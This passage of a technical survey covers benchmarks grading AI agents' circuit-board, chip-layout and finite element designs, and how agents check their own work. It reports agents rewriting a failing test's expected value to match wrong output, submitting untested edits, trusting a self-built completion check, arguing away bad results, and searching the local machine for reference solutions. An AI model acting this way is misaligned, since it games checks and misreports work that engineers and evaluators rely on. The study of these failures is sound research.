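An independent evaluator grades a finished design with tests the agent neither wrote nor saw. The agent can check its own work as often as it likes before submitting a file, and the evaluator then runs its separate tests on that file. These tests can expose a flawed design that passed the agent's own checks. Most of the sizing and routing experiments could not expose such designs, because the same program guided the agent and graded its work.

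### IC-Atlas: from specification to chip layout

*IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) set agents 24 digital and 9 analogue chip tasks. Each task starts from a specification and ends with a physical layout, so the agent has to choose the circuit's structure as well as draw it. Six agents made 396 runs, or two per agent on each task. Only 72 of the 288 final digital designs (25.0%) and 38 of the 108 analogue ones (35.2%) qualified.

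The evaluators run functional tests and physical checks on the submitted files. For digital circuits, they also analyse power and timing with the layout's wires included. Suppose a chip's clock ticks every 2 nanoseconds and one step of a calculation takes 1.8 nanoseconds. If the wires add 0.3 nanoseconds, the result arrives after the tick and the chip produces a wrong result, although its logic is correct. For analogue circuits, they run a simulation that includes parasitics extracted from the layout, the stage at which Yoshioka's converter failed.

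Wong found that agents had trouble keeping a valid design. An agent whose chip already meets the specification may try to make it smaller or faster, break a timing limit, and then keep repairing the broken version. Only the final submission determines whether the run qualifies. Saving every version that passes would prevent much of this, provided the agent's own checks agree with the evaluator's.

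Agents also struggled with interactions between design stages and with repairing faults that a tool had already diagnosed. An unknown share of the designs that didn't qualify had therefore already failed the agent's own checks, so the qualifying rates don't mean that agents wrongly believed three quarters of their designs were sound.

Wong introduces Optimization Trajectory Quality to measure how a run unfolds. It averages the quality of the best verified design so far over all the computing work in the run, then lowers the result if many of the versions along the way were invalid. Suppose two agents have no valid design until they reach their final quality of 0.8. One gets there after a tenth of the work and averages 0.72, while the other takes nine tenths and averages 0.08.

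### EDA Bench: boards that open in KiCad and don't work

The tasks in *EDA Bench* are reconstructions of real open-source circuit boards. They range in difficulty from breakouts, which are small boards that make a connector's pins easy to reach, to large carrier boards for computer modules. An agent receives a written prompt, KiCad, ngspice and internet access, and must deliver a complete project. All six agents in the main test could run KiCad's rule checks, so the test doesn't isolate what design-rule feedback adds.

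The grader simulates the finished board's copper, including estimated track parasitics, and compares the behaviour at the external connectors with a hidden contract that lists the signals they should carry and the expected measurements. The internal design may differ from the original, but a serious fault, such as a short circuit or a missing chip, caps the score.

| Agent | Boards the grader could read (of 35) | Score, weighted by difficulty |
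|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, low effort | 31 | 1.24% |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 35 | 2.79% |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 11 | 2.93% |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 21 | 4.58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1.13% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0% |

At medium effort, GPT-5.5 produced a readable project for every task but failed most of the electrical tests. Its boards typically had the right connectors with plausible labels. However, some pins carried the wrong signals, some pads were unconnected, and some circuits lacked the chip they needed to function.

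A rule check can miss faults like these because it compares the board with the agent's own schematic. If the schematic puts two pins on separate nets when they should share one, DRC finds both nets complete and reports no error. If a board that should convert 3.3 V signals to 5 V has no converter chip, ERC can miss the omission because it inspects only the pins that are present. The medium-effort boards also had short circuits between tracks on the same layer, which DRC normally reports. The agent must have either skipped that check or submitted the boards despite the errors.

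There is good evidence that the grader detects broken boards. All 35 original designs scored 100%, while 35 sabotaged versions, most with their working circuitry removed, scored at most 15%. The grader also gave low scores to versions of the originals with unrouted connections, isolated pads or power pins tied to ground.

There is less evidence that it accepts sound boards. Every control that scored well was an original design or a near copy, such as one with renamed parts, and none was a second engineer's design from the same prompt. The benchmark therefore hasn't measured $a$, the probability model's term for the chance that a correct design passes, for designs that differ much from the original.

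The scores by difficulty add to that doubt. The best agent averaged 13.75% on medium boards, 7.08% on hard ones and 2.00% on the most extreme. The overall averages imply that it scored only about 1.5% on the seven easiest boards. A USB-C breakout is little more than a connector, some pads and the tracks between them, so it is odd for an agent to do worse on such boards than on a battery charger. The prompts may omit details that the contracts require, such as pin order.

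In six further runs without web access, no agent produced a readable project. The benchmark attributes this to the agents' reliance on finding public sources. A failure this complete might also come from the set-up, since an agent doesn't need the web to write a file that KiCad can open. With web access, an agent could in principle have found the original board and copied it for full marks.

The 4.58% score dates from May 2026 and mixes partial credit, caps and an unknown number of unfair rejections, so it does not measure the share of boards that agents can get right.

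 The benchmark's firmer finding is that a readable project says very little about whether the board works.

Models also do badly when they only have to produce a schematic and a simulator grades it. In HWE-Bench, a related benchmark that *EDA Bench* cites, a model must write a schematic from scratch, given the circuit's requirements and a set of datasheets. The grader applies fixed electrical rules and then simulates the circuit. The best model passed 8.15% overall.

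Snorkel AI's *Cua-Bench* includes a rare direct count of wrong designs that an agent declared finished. The agent operated KiCad through its screen on 25 schematic-editing tasks. It ran out of steps on 16, completed four correctly, and declared five finished that were wrong. False completions were more than half of the nine tasks it finished, though that is a small sample. All four successes were changes to a single component of an existing schematic.

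### Which test the layouts fail

*AnalogLayoutWorld* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports each test separately, which makes it easier to see where designs fail. In each of its 40 tasks, the agent is given a finished analogue circuit, with transistor sizes, and has to produce only the layout. It has three hours, open-source tools for DRC, LVS, extraction and simulation, and a public set of simulation test setups. The evaluator then repeats the checks with its own trusted files and ignores the agent's reported results.

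Each of 13 combinations of model and harness made 120 attempts. Across all attempts, 91.1% produced a layout and 21.3% met every acceptance criterion. The table shows selected results.

| Agent | DRC | LVS | All simulations | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.2% | 98.3% | 82.5% | 70.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.5% | 91.7% | 80.0% | 62.5% |
| GLM-5.3 (in OpenCode) | 80.0% | 69.2% | 42.5% | 35.0% |
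| Kimi-K3 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (in its own harness) | 37.5% | 30.0% | 17.5% | 9.2% |
| Novara, the benchmark maker's own agent | 97.5% | 100% | 75.0% | 72.5% |

Acceptance rates varied widely around the 21.3% average. The two GPT agents had about two thirds of their layouts accepted, and the other 11 combinations about 13%. The weaker agents mostly failed DRC and LVS, which they could run themselves, so hidden tests can't explain many of their failures. Many ran short of time. GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3, hit the three-hour limit in 51 of its 120 attempts, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

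The feedback helped. Among attempts with a recorded passing self-check, 90.3% of first passes on the design-rule check (DRC) and 66.8% of first passes on the layout-versus-schematic check (LVS) came after at least one earlier try.

Of GPT-6 Astra's 120 layouts, 118 passed LVS and 99 passed every simulation, but only 85 were acceptable. Most of the drop from 99 to 85 was due to the layouts' shape, which the evaluator limits because a long thin block is hard to fit beside its neighbours on a chip.

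One task was to lay out an oscillator whose frequency depends on a control voltage. In all three attempts, GPT-6 Astra first tried folding a long resistor to save space. The folded version failed LVS because its extracted length didn't match the schematic, so the agent switched to a straight resistor 203 micrometres long. The finished layouts passed DRC, LVS and both simulations, but they were 23 to 26 times as long as they were wide, exceeding the limit of 4. In the second attempt, the agent built and verified a more compact transistor arrangement before going back to the long, narrow strip.

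Here the feedback helped push the design towards failure. LVS flagged the folded resistor but no tool flagged the strip, so the agent settled on the strip. The oscillator still works in simulation, so a design that this benchmark rejects isn't always broken.

### When the agent can run the evaluator's tests first

*ICLayout-Bench* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent run the full evaluation plan at any time and read the diagnostics and measurements. The evaluator then repeats the same plan on a frozen copy of the layout. It is independent in the sense that the agent can't alter it, but its tests aren't hidden, so a correct run of the plan should show the agent whether its layout will pass.

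The benchmark has 165 tasks, of which the experiments used 40, with time limits of one to 12 hours. An invalid layout scores zero. For a valid one, the score combines a credit $c_j$ between 0 and 1 for each objective, such as bandwidth or area, according to its weight $w_j$:

$$S = 100\,G\prod_j c_j^{\,w_j}$$

where $G$ is 1 if the layout passes every required check and 0 otherwise. Because the credits multiply and none can exceed 1, an agent can't make up for poor bandwidth by shrinking the layout below its target. On one small amplifier, area had a weight of 25% and a target of 240 square micrometres. A layout by GPT-6.1 Terra took up 306, which cut its score by about 6%.

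Average scores on the 21 public tasks ranged from 4.22 to 80.26, with GPT-6 Astra the highest. On the 19 private tasks they ranged from 1.43 to 67.01, with GPT-6.1 Sol the highest. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-6 Astra scored 80.26 on the public tasks at medium effort but 77.23 at high effort.

Seven models laid out the small amplifier at high effort, with an hour each, and five of the layouts were valid. GLM-5.3 Flash's layout failed both DRC and LVS. GPT-6 Luna's passed both but failed at parasitic extraction. Both agents had access to the tests their layouts failed, so these failures came from skipping a check, running out of time or being unable to fix the layout.

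In the same task, one test injects a current into the silicon around the transistors and measures how much of the disturbance reaches the output. GPT-6.1 Terra added contacts that drain such currents away, which cut the worst disturbance from 1.31 to 0.037 millivolts. The contacts enlarged the layout by 6%, but the agent then packed it more tightly, making it smaller than it had been without them. Without that test, the agent would have had little reason to add the contacts.

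*Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) isolates the final verifier. Agents design analogue circuits from a specification, with hours of simulator use, and the verifier then tests the finished circuit against that specification. Models that do well at coding tend to do well here too, but coding scores leave much of the difference between models unexplained.

### EEBench and the trend

*Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) introduced EngDesign, a benchmark that independently grades designs from several branches of engineering. According to the *EngDesign* project page, each task includes a reference solution, which shows that the task is possible, and scripts that test the submitted design and score it out of 100.

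EEBench scores agents on a range of electrical engineering work, including circuit-board layout. Posch (2026) reports in *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?* that GPT-6 Astra scored 69.3%, plus or minus 10 points, in September 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored about the same but was slower and more expensive. In 2024, the electronics site Hackaday looked at language models for circuit-board design and concluded that an engineer might as well do the whole job by hand.

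The developers of atopile run EEBench. Atopile is a system for designing KiCad boards in code, aimed largely at AI agents, so its developers have a commercial interest in people believing that agents can do this work. They also choose the tasks and the marking scheme, though none of this means the score is wrong.

Other benchmark makers also have products to sell. ChipAgents, a startup that automates chip design, released a benchmark with Nvidia on which the best agent, running Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored only 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. Novara's makers rank their own agent first in *AnalogLayoutWorld*. Novara clearly leads GPT-6 Astra on the combined score, 0.815 to 0.748, but has only two more accepted layouts, 87 to 85.

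The scores of 4.58%, 16.6% and 69.3% from three benchmarks reflect differences in tasks and pass marks more than progress. Comparing successive models on one benchmark shows progress better. In *AnalogLayoutWorld*, GLM-5.2 had no layouts accepted, and GLM-5.3 had 35.0% accepted in the same harness. Kimi-K2.6, from April 2026, also had none accepted, while the later Kimi-K3 reached 20.0%. Agents are improving quickly at this work, so results from early 2026 are already a poor guide to what current agents can do.

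### What the evaluators leave out

An independent evaluator still consists of an engine, a test setup and an acceptance criterion, and it can pass a faulty design just as an agent's own check can. *AnalogLayoutWorld* documents one such case, in a voltage regulator that has to deliver 30 milliamps. In DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's layout, all of that current passes through ten vias between two wiring layers, while GPT-6 Astra's layout has 462. The chip process allows 0.48 milliamps per via at 90 °C, so ten vias can safely carry 4.8 milliamps, and the regulator needs at least 63 vias.

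Overloaded vias can wear out as the current gradually displaces their metal. The layout still passed DRC, LVS and every simulation, because it breaks no spacing rule, its connections match the schematic, and SPICE treats a via as a resistor that can carry any current indefinitely. The evaluator measures the quality of power wiring, but that measure counts for at most 1.5% of the total score and has no pass mark. The layout scored 0.84 out of 1, against 0.96 for GPT-6 Astra's, and counts as accepted under the benchmark's rules.

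In the same benchmark, the agent and the evaluator also have the same open-source programs for extraction and simulation. If the extraction program miscounted the coupling between wires, as the one in Yoshioka's experiment did, the agent's check and the evaluator's could both accept the faulty layout, even with separate test files.

Even small error rates in an evaluator matter, especially for weaker agents. Suppose an evaluator wrongly rejects 10% of sound layouts and wrongly accepts 10% of faulty ones. With GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rate of 70.8%, about 76% of its layouts would be sound, and about 3% of the accepted ones would be faulty. With GLM-5.3's acceptance rate of 35.0%, about a fifth of the accepted layouts would be faulty.

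The benchmark papers mostly acknowledge such limits. *EDA Bench* uses generic chip models and doesn't test for overheating, electrical safety or whether the power supplies switch on in the right order. Li, Ma and colleagues extract both resistance and capacitance for some tasks but only capacitance for others. None of these evaluators measures a physical chip or board, so they can't show whether an accepted design would work once built. That requires a prototype, and Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) reports three that worked without any fixes to their circuitry.

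## What agents had checked when they submitted wrong finite element code

A pass rate measures only how many finished designs fail. Finding out what the agent tested before submitting them requires going through its record of the code it ran, the output it received and what it did next. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, collected 249 records of finite element work that ended in a wrong submission and classified the weaknesses in the agents' checks. Finite element analysis computes how a structure deforms by dividing it into small pieces.

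A circuit agent runs its netlist in ngspice, a simulator it didn't write. These agents had to write the finite element program themselves, and running it in Python guaranteed only that the code was executed as written. That leaves more room for error than calling a trusted solver. In both jobs, though, the agent decides what to test and which result counts as a pass, and most of the weaknesses in the records concern those decisions.

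### The tasks and the two measures of success

Each of the 17 tasks asks for one Python function and describes the physics, the numerical method, the inputs and the outputs in detail. Some functions compute the stress in a metal bar stretched too far to spring back. Others compute the bending of a thin plate, the large deformation of a rubber-like solid, the gradual opening of a bonded joint, or the vibration of a three-dimensional part. Several tasks come in versions that supply all, some or none of the helper functions in the reference solution. The evaluator runs the submitted function on inputs the agent hasn't seen and compares the results with the reference, and any mismatch counts as a failure.

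Fifteen models wrote each function in one response, without running any code. Six of them also worked as agents that could run Python, read the output and revise. Every model attempted each task five times in each setting.

Hamdi and colleagues report the share of trials that succeed, along with two measures that imagine three attempts at each task. Pass@3 is the chance that at least one of the three succeeds, and Pass³ is the chance that all three do. For a task with $c$ successes in five trials, the estimates are

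$$\text{Pass@3} = 1-\frac{\binom{5-c}{3}}{\binom{5}{3}}, \qquad \text{Pass}^3 = \frac{\binom{c}{3}}{\binom{5}{3}}$$

There are ten ways to choose three trials out of five. If three of the five succeeded, every choice includes at least one success, so Pass@3 is 100%. Only one choice is all successes, so Pass³ is 10%. With four successes, Pass³ is 40%.

Pass@3 is the relevant figure if somebody can tell which of three programs is right, but Pass³ is more informative if an engineer uses whatever the agent submits. One failed trial on a task that a model otherwise always solves lowers its Pass³ by 3.5 points, so small differences in Pass³ between models mean little.

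### What running the code added

The six agents worked in two harnesses. SimpleAgent, which Hamdi and colleagues built for the study, lets an agent only run Python or submit, and it accepts a submission only if the latest run ended without an error. OpenHands is an open-source framework for coding agents that gives them a command line, files that persist between steps and a web browser. Both harnesses allowed 2 million tokens and two hours per trial.

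| Model | Single trial, no tools | Single trial, SimpleAgent | Single trial, OpenHands | Pass³, no tools | Pass³, SimpleAgent | Pass³, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 85.9% | 84.7% | 65.9% | 77.1% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2% | 75.3% | 82.4% | 52.4% | 64.1% | 72.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4% | 72.9% | 52.9% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 30.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.6% | 60.0% | 57.6% | 42.9% | 41.2% | 42.9% |
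| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 57.6% | 56.5% | 38.8% | 38.2% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 65.9% | 44.7% | 14.1% | 53.5% | 27.1% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash, the weakest of the six without tools, gained the most. Its single-trial score doubled with SimpleAgent, and on the elastic bar vibration task it went from no successes in five trials to succeeding in all five. Claude Opus 5 had less room to improve, but its Pass³ rose by 11 points. With SimpleAgent, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded at least occasionally on more tasks, raising its Pass@3 from 70.6% to 80.6%, but it didn't become more dependable, as its Pass³ stayed the same.

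Results got worse on some tasks. Across the 102 combinations of six models and 17 tasks, SimpleAgent raised the number of successes in 41 and lowered it in 12, while OpenHands raised it in 31 and lowered it in 18. With five trials per combination, a drop from five successes to four may be chance, but two of the OpenHands drops were from five to none. In one, Kimi K3 used up its tokens in all five trials of a bonded-joint task without submitting anything. In the other, GPT-5.6 Luna submitted a program in all five trials of a three-dimensional vibration task, and every one was wrong. Running out of tokens or time ended 83 of the 510 OpenHands trials and only nine of the 510 SimpleAgent trials.

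OpenHands also gave its agents internet access, and some downloaded material from the public repository of an earlier version of the benchmark. In preliminary runs, some agents had searched the local machine for the reference solutions, so Hamdi and colleagues isolated the harness from those files before the main experiment.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the tools. Claude Fable 5.1 had a Pass³ of 79.4% without running any code, slightly higher than the best of the 12 combinations of model and harness in the table.

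The agents submitted 926 programs, of which 249 (27%) were wrong. In the false-pass formula, this means that 73% of accepted drafts were correct. The share of wrong programs ranged from about 12% for Claude Opus 5 to 41% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The later analysis found some form of self-verification in all 249 records of wrong submissions.

### Models that write good code and weak tests

One possible explanation is that the models write poor tests even when they write good programs. Hamdi and colleagues measured the two skills separately for all 15 models, using a method from the first version of the benchmark.

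That version, by Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues (2025), in *FEM-Bench*, has 33 introductory tasks. The model writes tests, and a test succeeds only if it accepts the reference program and rejects every faulty program that the researchers have prepared for it. One of the faulty programs computes the stiffness of a beam with two inputs swapped, the second moments of area $I_y$ and $I_z$. These describe how strongly the beam resists bending about its two cross-axes. A ruler, for example, bends easily one way and hardly at all the other. The researchers' own test fixes the beam at one end, pushes the free end with force $F$ and compares the movement with the textbook formula

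$$\delta = \frac{F L^3}{3 E I}$$

where $L$ is the beam's length and $E$ the stiffness of its material. It uses 0.04 for $I_y$ and 0.06 for $I_z$. Had it used a square beam, for which the two values are equal, the swapped program would have passed.

On the more advanced of these tasks, writing tests was harder than writing the code. Nine of the ten models correctly programmed an analysis of a frame's buckling load when they had all the helper functions, but none wrote a successful test for it.

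Newer models do better, but those that are good at writing code still aren't always good at writing tests. On the 17 harder tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 led at writing code with 87.1%, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-6 Astra led at writing tests with 82.6% and scored 82.4% on code. GPT-5.6 Luna came third on tests with 74.3%, although barely half of its programs were right. The two percentages measure different things, so the rankings are more informative than the gap between a model's two scores.

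The difference is most extreme on individual tasks. On plate bending with all the helpers supplied, Fable 5.1 wrote a correct program in all five trials but never wrote a successful test. Another task asks for the shape functions of the Specht element, a triangular plate element. These are the formulas that describe how displacement varies inside the element. GPT-6 Astra's tests for this task succeeded every time, but its program failed in all five trials.

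The test-writing scores probably overstate how well the models can judge their own work. The prompt names each test and describes the behaviour it should check, whereas an agent working alone has to decide what needs testing.

### Six ways to pass one's own tests

To classify the wrong submissions, Hamdi and colleagues first read more than 20 records and refined a set of label definitions on trial runs. Three language models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) then separately labelled all 249 records, using the reference program and the evaluator's results for comparison. They chose identical labels for 104 records. GPT-6 Astra decided the other 145 and could add labels that none of the three had chosen. A record can have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

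| Weakness in the agent's checks | Records | Share of 249 | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests cover too few cases | 182 | 73.1% | 0.61 |
| Tests check only general properties | 175 | 70.3% | 0.67 |
| Tests share an error with the code | 71 | 28.5% | 0.73 |
| Agent changes the test to fit the output | 30 | 12.0% | 0.72 |
| Agent changes the code after testing it | 15 | 6.0% | 0.88 |
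| Tests tolerate meaningful errors | 11 | 4.4% | 0.55 |

The last column is Fleiss' kappa for the three initial judges only. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

#### Too few cases

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program to analyze the vibration of three-dimensional parts and tested it only on a unit cube aligned with the axes. The program passed those tests but failed when the evaluator also ran it on a mesh of distorted elements.

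A cube is an easy case for a specific reason. A finite element program treats each brick-shaped element as a standard cube that it stretches and skews into place. The Jacobian matrix records that distortion at each point:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial x_i}{\partial \xi_j}$$

Here $\xi$ is a position in the standard cube, whose coordinates run from −1 to 1, and $x$ is the matching position in the real element. For a unit cube lined up with the axes, $J$ is half the identity matrix everywhere. A program that mistakenly swaps the rows and columns of $J$, or computes it only at the centre of the element, still gives the right answer for this cube, so testing the cube under different forces would not reveal either mistake. For a distorted element, either mistake usually gives a wrong answer.

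*VerifierBench* (2026) found the same habit in agents that write programs to judge other agents' software repairs. Some of these programs contained conditions that the task didn't justify, such as accepting changes only in certain files. In eight of 16 cases, the agent had tested its program only on solutions that the unjustified condition allowed, so more tests of that kind would not have exposed the problem.

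#### General properties only

On the same vibration task, GLM-5.2 checked that its stiffness matrix was symmetric, that moving the whole part without deforming it produced the right response, and that the Jacobian of a unit cube had the right determinant. All three checks passed, and the agent took this as confirmation that its method was correct, but the program failed on the distorted mesh.

Every correct program has these properties, but so do many wrong ones. If a program doubles every number in the stiffness matrix, which converts displacements into forces, the matrix is still symmetric and a rigid movement still produces no force, but every displacement under load is half as large as it should be. Human engineers have overrated general checks too. In the patch test, a small group of elements has to reproduce a known exact solution. Some elements pass but don't approach the right answer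 as the mesh becomes finer, though engineers long supposed that any element that passed would.

This problem also occurs with established solvers. In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) had language models prepare simulations of underground carbon dioxide storage for GEOS, an open-source simulator. Their physical checks included testing whether the mass of stored gas grew by the amount injected, and separate checks compared the simulation with the user's request. They needed both kinds because some simulations passed the physical checks but differed from the problem description. For instance, a simulation that injects half the requested amount can still conserve mass.

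General checks and thin coverage often occur together, with 137 of the 249 records showing both. Only 29 records show neither.

#### An error in both the code and the test

Kimi K3 had to write a program that computes the stress in a metal that hardens as it deforms. It misread one of the material parameters and used the same misreading to calculate the expected results for its tests. The program passed those tests but failed four of the evaluator's five checks.

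The code and the check both rely on the same misreading of the parameter, so only an independent result, such as a published example or a calculation by someone who read the parameter correctly, would reveal the error.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in scientific research. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments, then wrote a launch program that left out four of them. It built its completion check from the launcher's list, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent kept trusting it in later reviews. People read 64 records from the study and found that in 58 the agent had treated limited checks as proof of more than they showed, or had accepted results despite contrary evidence.

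#### A test altered to fit the output

Kimi K3 also worked on a related hardening problem. This time its test had the correct expected stress, which differed from the program's output. The agent replaced the expected value with a calculation that matched the output and did not change the program. The program passed the new tests but failed three of five checks.

In 12% of the wrong submissions, the agent altered a test or reinterpreted its result to explain away a discrepancy. Better coverage wouldn't have helped in these cases, because the test had already found the fault. Something similar nearly happened with the low-pass filter described earlier, when redefining the cutoff made a failed measurement pass.

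An agent can also explain away a bad result without changing the test. Chiang and He (2026), in *False Summit and Silent Drift*, followed a researcher with no background in the field who used GPT and Claude agents to simulate graphene growing on copper foil. In one version the graphene covered the copper about 200 times too fast. Among other errors, the agent had left out the factor $(1-\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the share of the surface already covered, so growth didn't slow down as bare copper ran out. Through three revisions the agent defended its results with a reasonable-sounding argument about the relative speeds of reaction and gas flow, which a beginner had little chance of refuting.

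Chiang and He therefore set the pass criteria before each stage and took them from hand calculations, conservation laws and published values. One criterion was that the gas should lose no methane when the surface reaction was turned off. A faulty transport equation had produced a false methane loss of up to about 73%, which looked like the result of a real reaction. A criterion chosen in advance can still be wrong, but the agent can't adjust it to suit the output.

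#### Late changes and loose tolerances

GPT-5.6 Luna passed its tests on a hardening task, then changed how its program updated the permanent strain and submitted the new version without running it. In the evaluator, the accumulated permanent strain was negative, which is impossible for a quantity that can only grow. Fourteen of the 15 cases of this kind occurred in SimpleAgent, which checks that the latest run ended without an error but not that the agent submits the code it ran. The harness could prevent this by storing each tested version and submitting only one of those.

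The tolerance in Luna's test for the vibration task was larger than the displacement itself. If a part should move by 0.001 mm and the test accepts anything within 0.01 mm, a program that always returns zero will pass. The program Luna submitted failed all six of the evaluator's checks.

### Coverage gaps outnumber shared errors

In 182 wrong submissions, the agent's checks covered too little, and in 71 they shared an error with the code. This is fairly good news for self-verification, because a gap in coverage is easier to fix than a misreading. For example, the vibration task's description allows any mesh of eight-cornered elements, so an agent could have learned from it alone that testing a cube wasn't enough.

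The percentages cover only failed submissions. They leave out agents that tested only a cube but still wrote a correct program, and faults that a test caught before submission. They therefore don't measure how often limited testing leads to failure, or what share of all faults the agents missed. The probability model's $s$, the share of faulty drafts in the blind spot, could be well above or below 28.5%.

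Thin coverage is also an easy label to assign in hindsight. If a faulty program passes tests with correct expected results and sensible tolerances, the tests must have missed something. The judges knew where each program had failed, so they could look for the missing case.

Some gaps in coverage are also shared misunderstandings. The low-pass filter's load was missing from both the design and the test, but the record would probably count as thin coverage under these definitions because the test contained no wrong number. The agent that tested only a cube may have overlooked distorted elements both when it wrote the program and when it tested it. The 71 records include only errors that a judge could see in both the program and the test, and omissions are harder to see.

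The mix also varied between models. Claude Opus 5 had thin coverage in 10 of its 19 wrong submissions and shared errors in seven, while GPT-5.6 Luna had thin coverage in 59 of its 68 and shared errors in 11. Kimi K3, which is weaker than Opus 5, had the highest proportion of shared errors, 16 out of 37. A stronger model may cover the obvious cases and be left with misreadings that more tests won't catch, but Kimi K3's results don't fit that explanation, and 19 records from Opus 5 are too few to establish a trend.

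The exact shares are also uncertain because language models did the labelling, and Hamdi and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have misclassified some records. The final share for every weakness is higher than the average across the three initial judges, which was 68.1% for thin coverage and 23.4% for shared errors, so GPT-6 Astra tended to add labels. An error of several points either way would leave the same three weaknesses as the most common, although the top two are too close to rank.

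### A coder and a separate tester

Because of these findings, Hamdi and colleagues tried having a second agent do the testing. Both agents receive the task description, but each has its own conversation history. The coder can run its program up to three times before it has to hand over a version. The tester gets that version in compiled form, which it can run without seeing the source code, and writes its tests from the description. It keeps its tests between versions but may rewrite or remove them. The coder receives written feedback and the names of the failed tests. Only the tester can approve a submission, and only when all its current tests pass.

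This arrangement addresses several of the six weaknesses. The coder can't edit a test to fit its output or change the code after the last test. The tester may still misread the description, but it doesn't start from the coder's interpretation.

One record shows the process working. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program for the large deformation of a rubber-like solid, without any helper functions, and GPT-6 Astra tested it. The first version matched an exact solution for uniform stretching to within about $1.4 \times 10^{-11}$, and an agent working alone might well have taken this as proof that the program was correct. Astra tried other loads and meshes, and seven of its 15 tests failed. Fable used this feedback to correct the tangent, the matrix that describes how forces change as the solid deforms, but four tests still failed.

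Astra then moved the whole boundary sideways by the same amount. The interior should have moved with it, but one interior point ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative of a shape function and fixed it. The third version passed all 27 tests that Astra had accumulated by then, and the evaluator accepted it. The test that exposed the last fault checked a general property. GLM-5.2 had relied too heavily on this kind of check, whereas Astra used it alongside many others.

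The overall scores were the highest in the study. With Astra as coder and Fable as tester, Pass³ was 88.8% and Pass@3 was 97.6%. With the roles reversed, they were 84.7% and 91.8%.

| Arrangement | Single trial | Pass³ |
|---|---|---|
| Astra alone, no tools | 82.4% | 68.8% |
| Astra codes, Fable tests | 92.9% | 88.8% |
| Fable alone, no tools | 87.1% | 79.4% |
| Fable codes, Astra tests | 88.2% | 84.7% |

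The comparison changes too much at once to show whether the separate tester caused these gains. Neither Fable nor Astra worked alone as an agent in this study, so the pairs can only be compared with single responses written without tools. The pairs could run code, revise it and draw on a second model's knowledge. Running code alone raised Claude Opus 5's Pass³ by 11 points and DeepSeek V4 Flash's by 39. Astra gained 20 points as a coder and Fable gained five, both within the range that tools alone had produced in other models. Hamdi and colleagues call the experiment exploratory and recommend comparing the pairs with single agents that have the same computing budget. Song's earlier comparison of reviewers came closer to isolating the reviewer's effect, though it used planted errors.

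Fable improved less than its Pass³ suggests. It succeeded in 74 of 85 trials without tools and in 75 with tools and a tester. Pass³ rose because the failures were concentrated in three tasks instead of four, and failing a task five times lowers Pass³ no more than failing it three times.

The tester also approved some wrong programs. Of the 170 programs the two pairings submitted, 16 failed the evaluator. Eight of these were for the Specht shape functions, and seven were for plate bending without helper functions, which uses the same element. When the prompt for the plate task supplied only the shape functions, both pairings solved it in all five trials. Nearly all the mistaken approvals therefore seem to come from one set of formulas that neither model could reliably produce.

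Both models had scored 100% at writing tests for those shape functions when the researchers chose what to test and prepared the faulty programs. As testers working from the description, they each approved a wrong version in four trials out of five. A tester can confirm that a formula has the properties it should have, but several wrong formulas may have them too. On plate bending without helpers, each pair succeeded as often as its coder had alone, which was three times in five for Astra and never for Fable, even with Astra testing Fable's code.

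## Experiments on who writes and reads the check

The coder and tester pairs in the finite element study did well, but they differed from a lone agent in several ways at once. Other experiments separate these differences better. In some, a model writes a check and researchers run it on designs they know to be sound or faulty. In others, researchers keep the design the same and change the reviewer.

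### Agents that write design-rule checks

Chip manufacturers supply their own design-rule check (DRC). Engineers write it by translating thousands of written rules into scripts, short programs that a DRC engine runs on a layout. If an agent writes a script and misreads the rule, the script may pass every layout that breaks that rule.

*DRC-Coder* (2024) uses two agents to write design-rule-check code. A planner interprets the rule, a programmer writes the code, and they revise it until its reports match the violations a commercial checker found in the same layouts. The method needs a trusted checker, or layouts that an expert has labelled by hand, so it is of little use for a new rule.

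*Rule2DRC* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2026) gives agents only the written rule and the scripting language's manual. The benchmark has 1,000 rules, 310 of them from a real chip process, and 13,921 hidden layouts. A script succeeds only if it gives the same verdict as the correct script on every layout for its rule, including some that break the rule by the smallest possible margin.

One rule requires certain high-voltage regions to stay at least 0.55 micrometres away from a well, a specially treated area of the silicon, and not to overlap it. Suppose one script measures the gap but ignores overlaps, and another wrongly flags a gap of exactly 0.55. Both scripts correctly reject a gap of 0.30 and accept a gap of 1.00, so testing them on those layouts would catch neither error. Catching both requires a layout with an overlap and another with a gap of exactly 0.55.

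Kim and colleagues' tester, SplitTester, searches for such layouts. It starts from up to 20 candidate scripts by the same model.

1. The model writes eight test layouts and predicts whether each one breaks the rule.
2. Every script runs on every layout. Scripts with identical verdicts form a group, and each group's score is the share of predictions it matches.
3. SplitTester picks the group with the highest product of score and size, shows the model three scripts from it and asks for a layout on which they would disagree.
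4. All the scripts run on the new layout and SplitTester regroups them. It repeats this for up to eight new layouts, but stops early if one fails to split its group.
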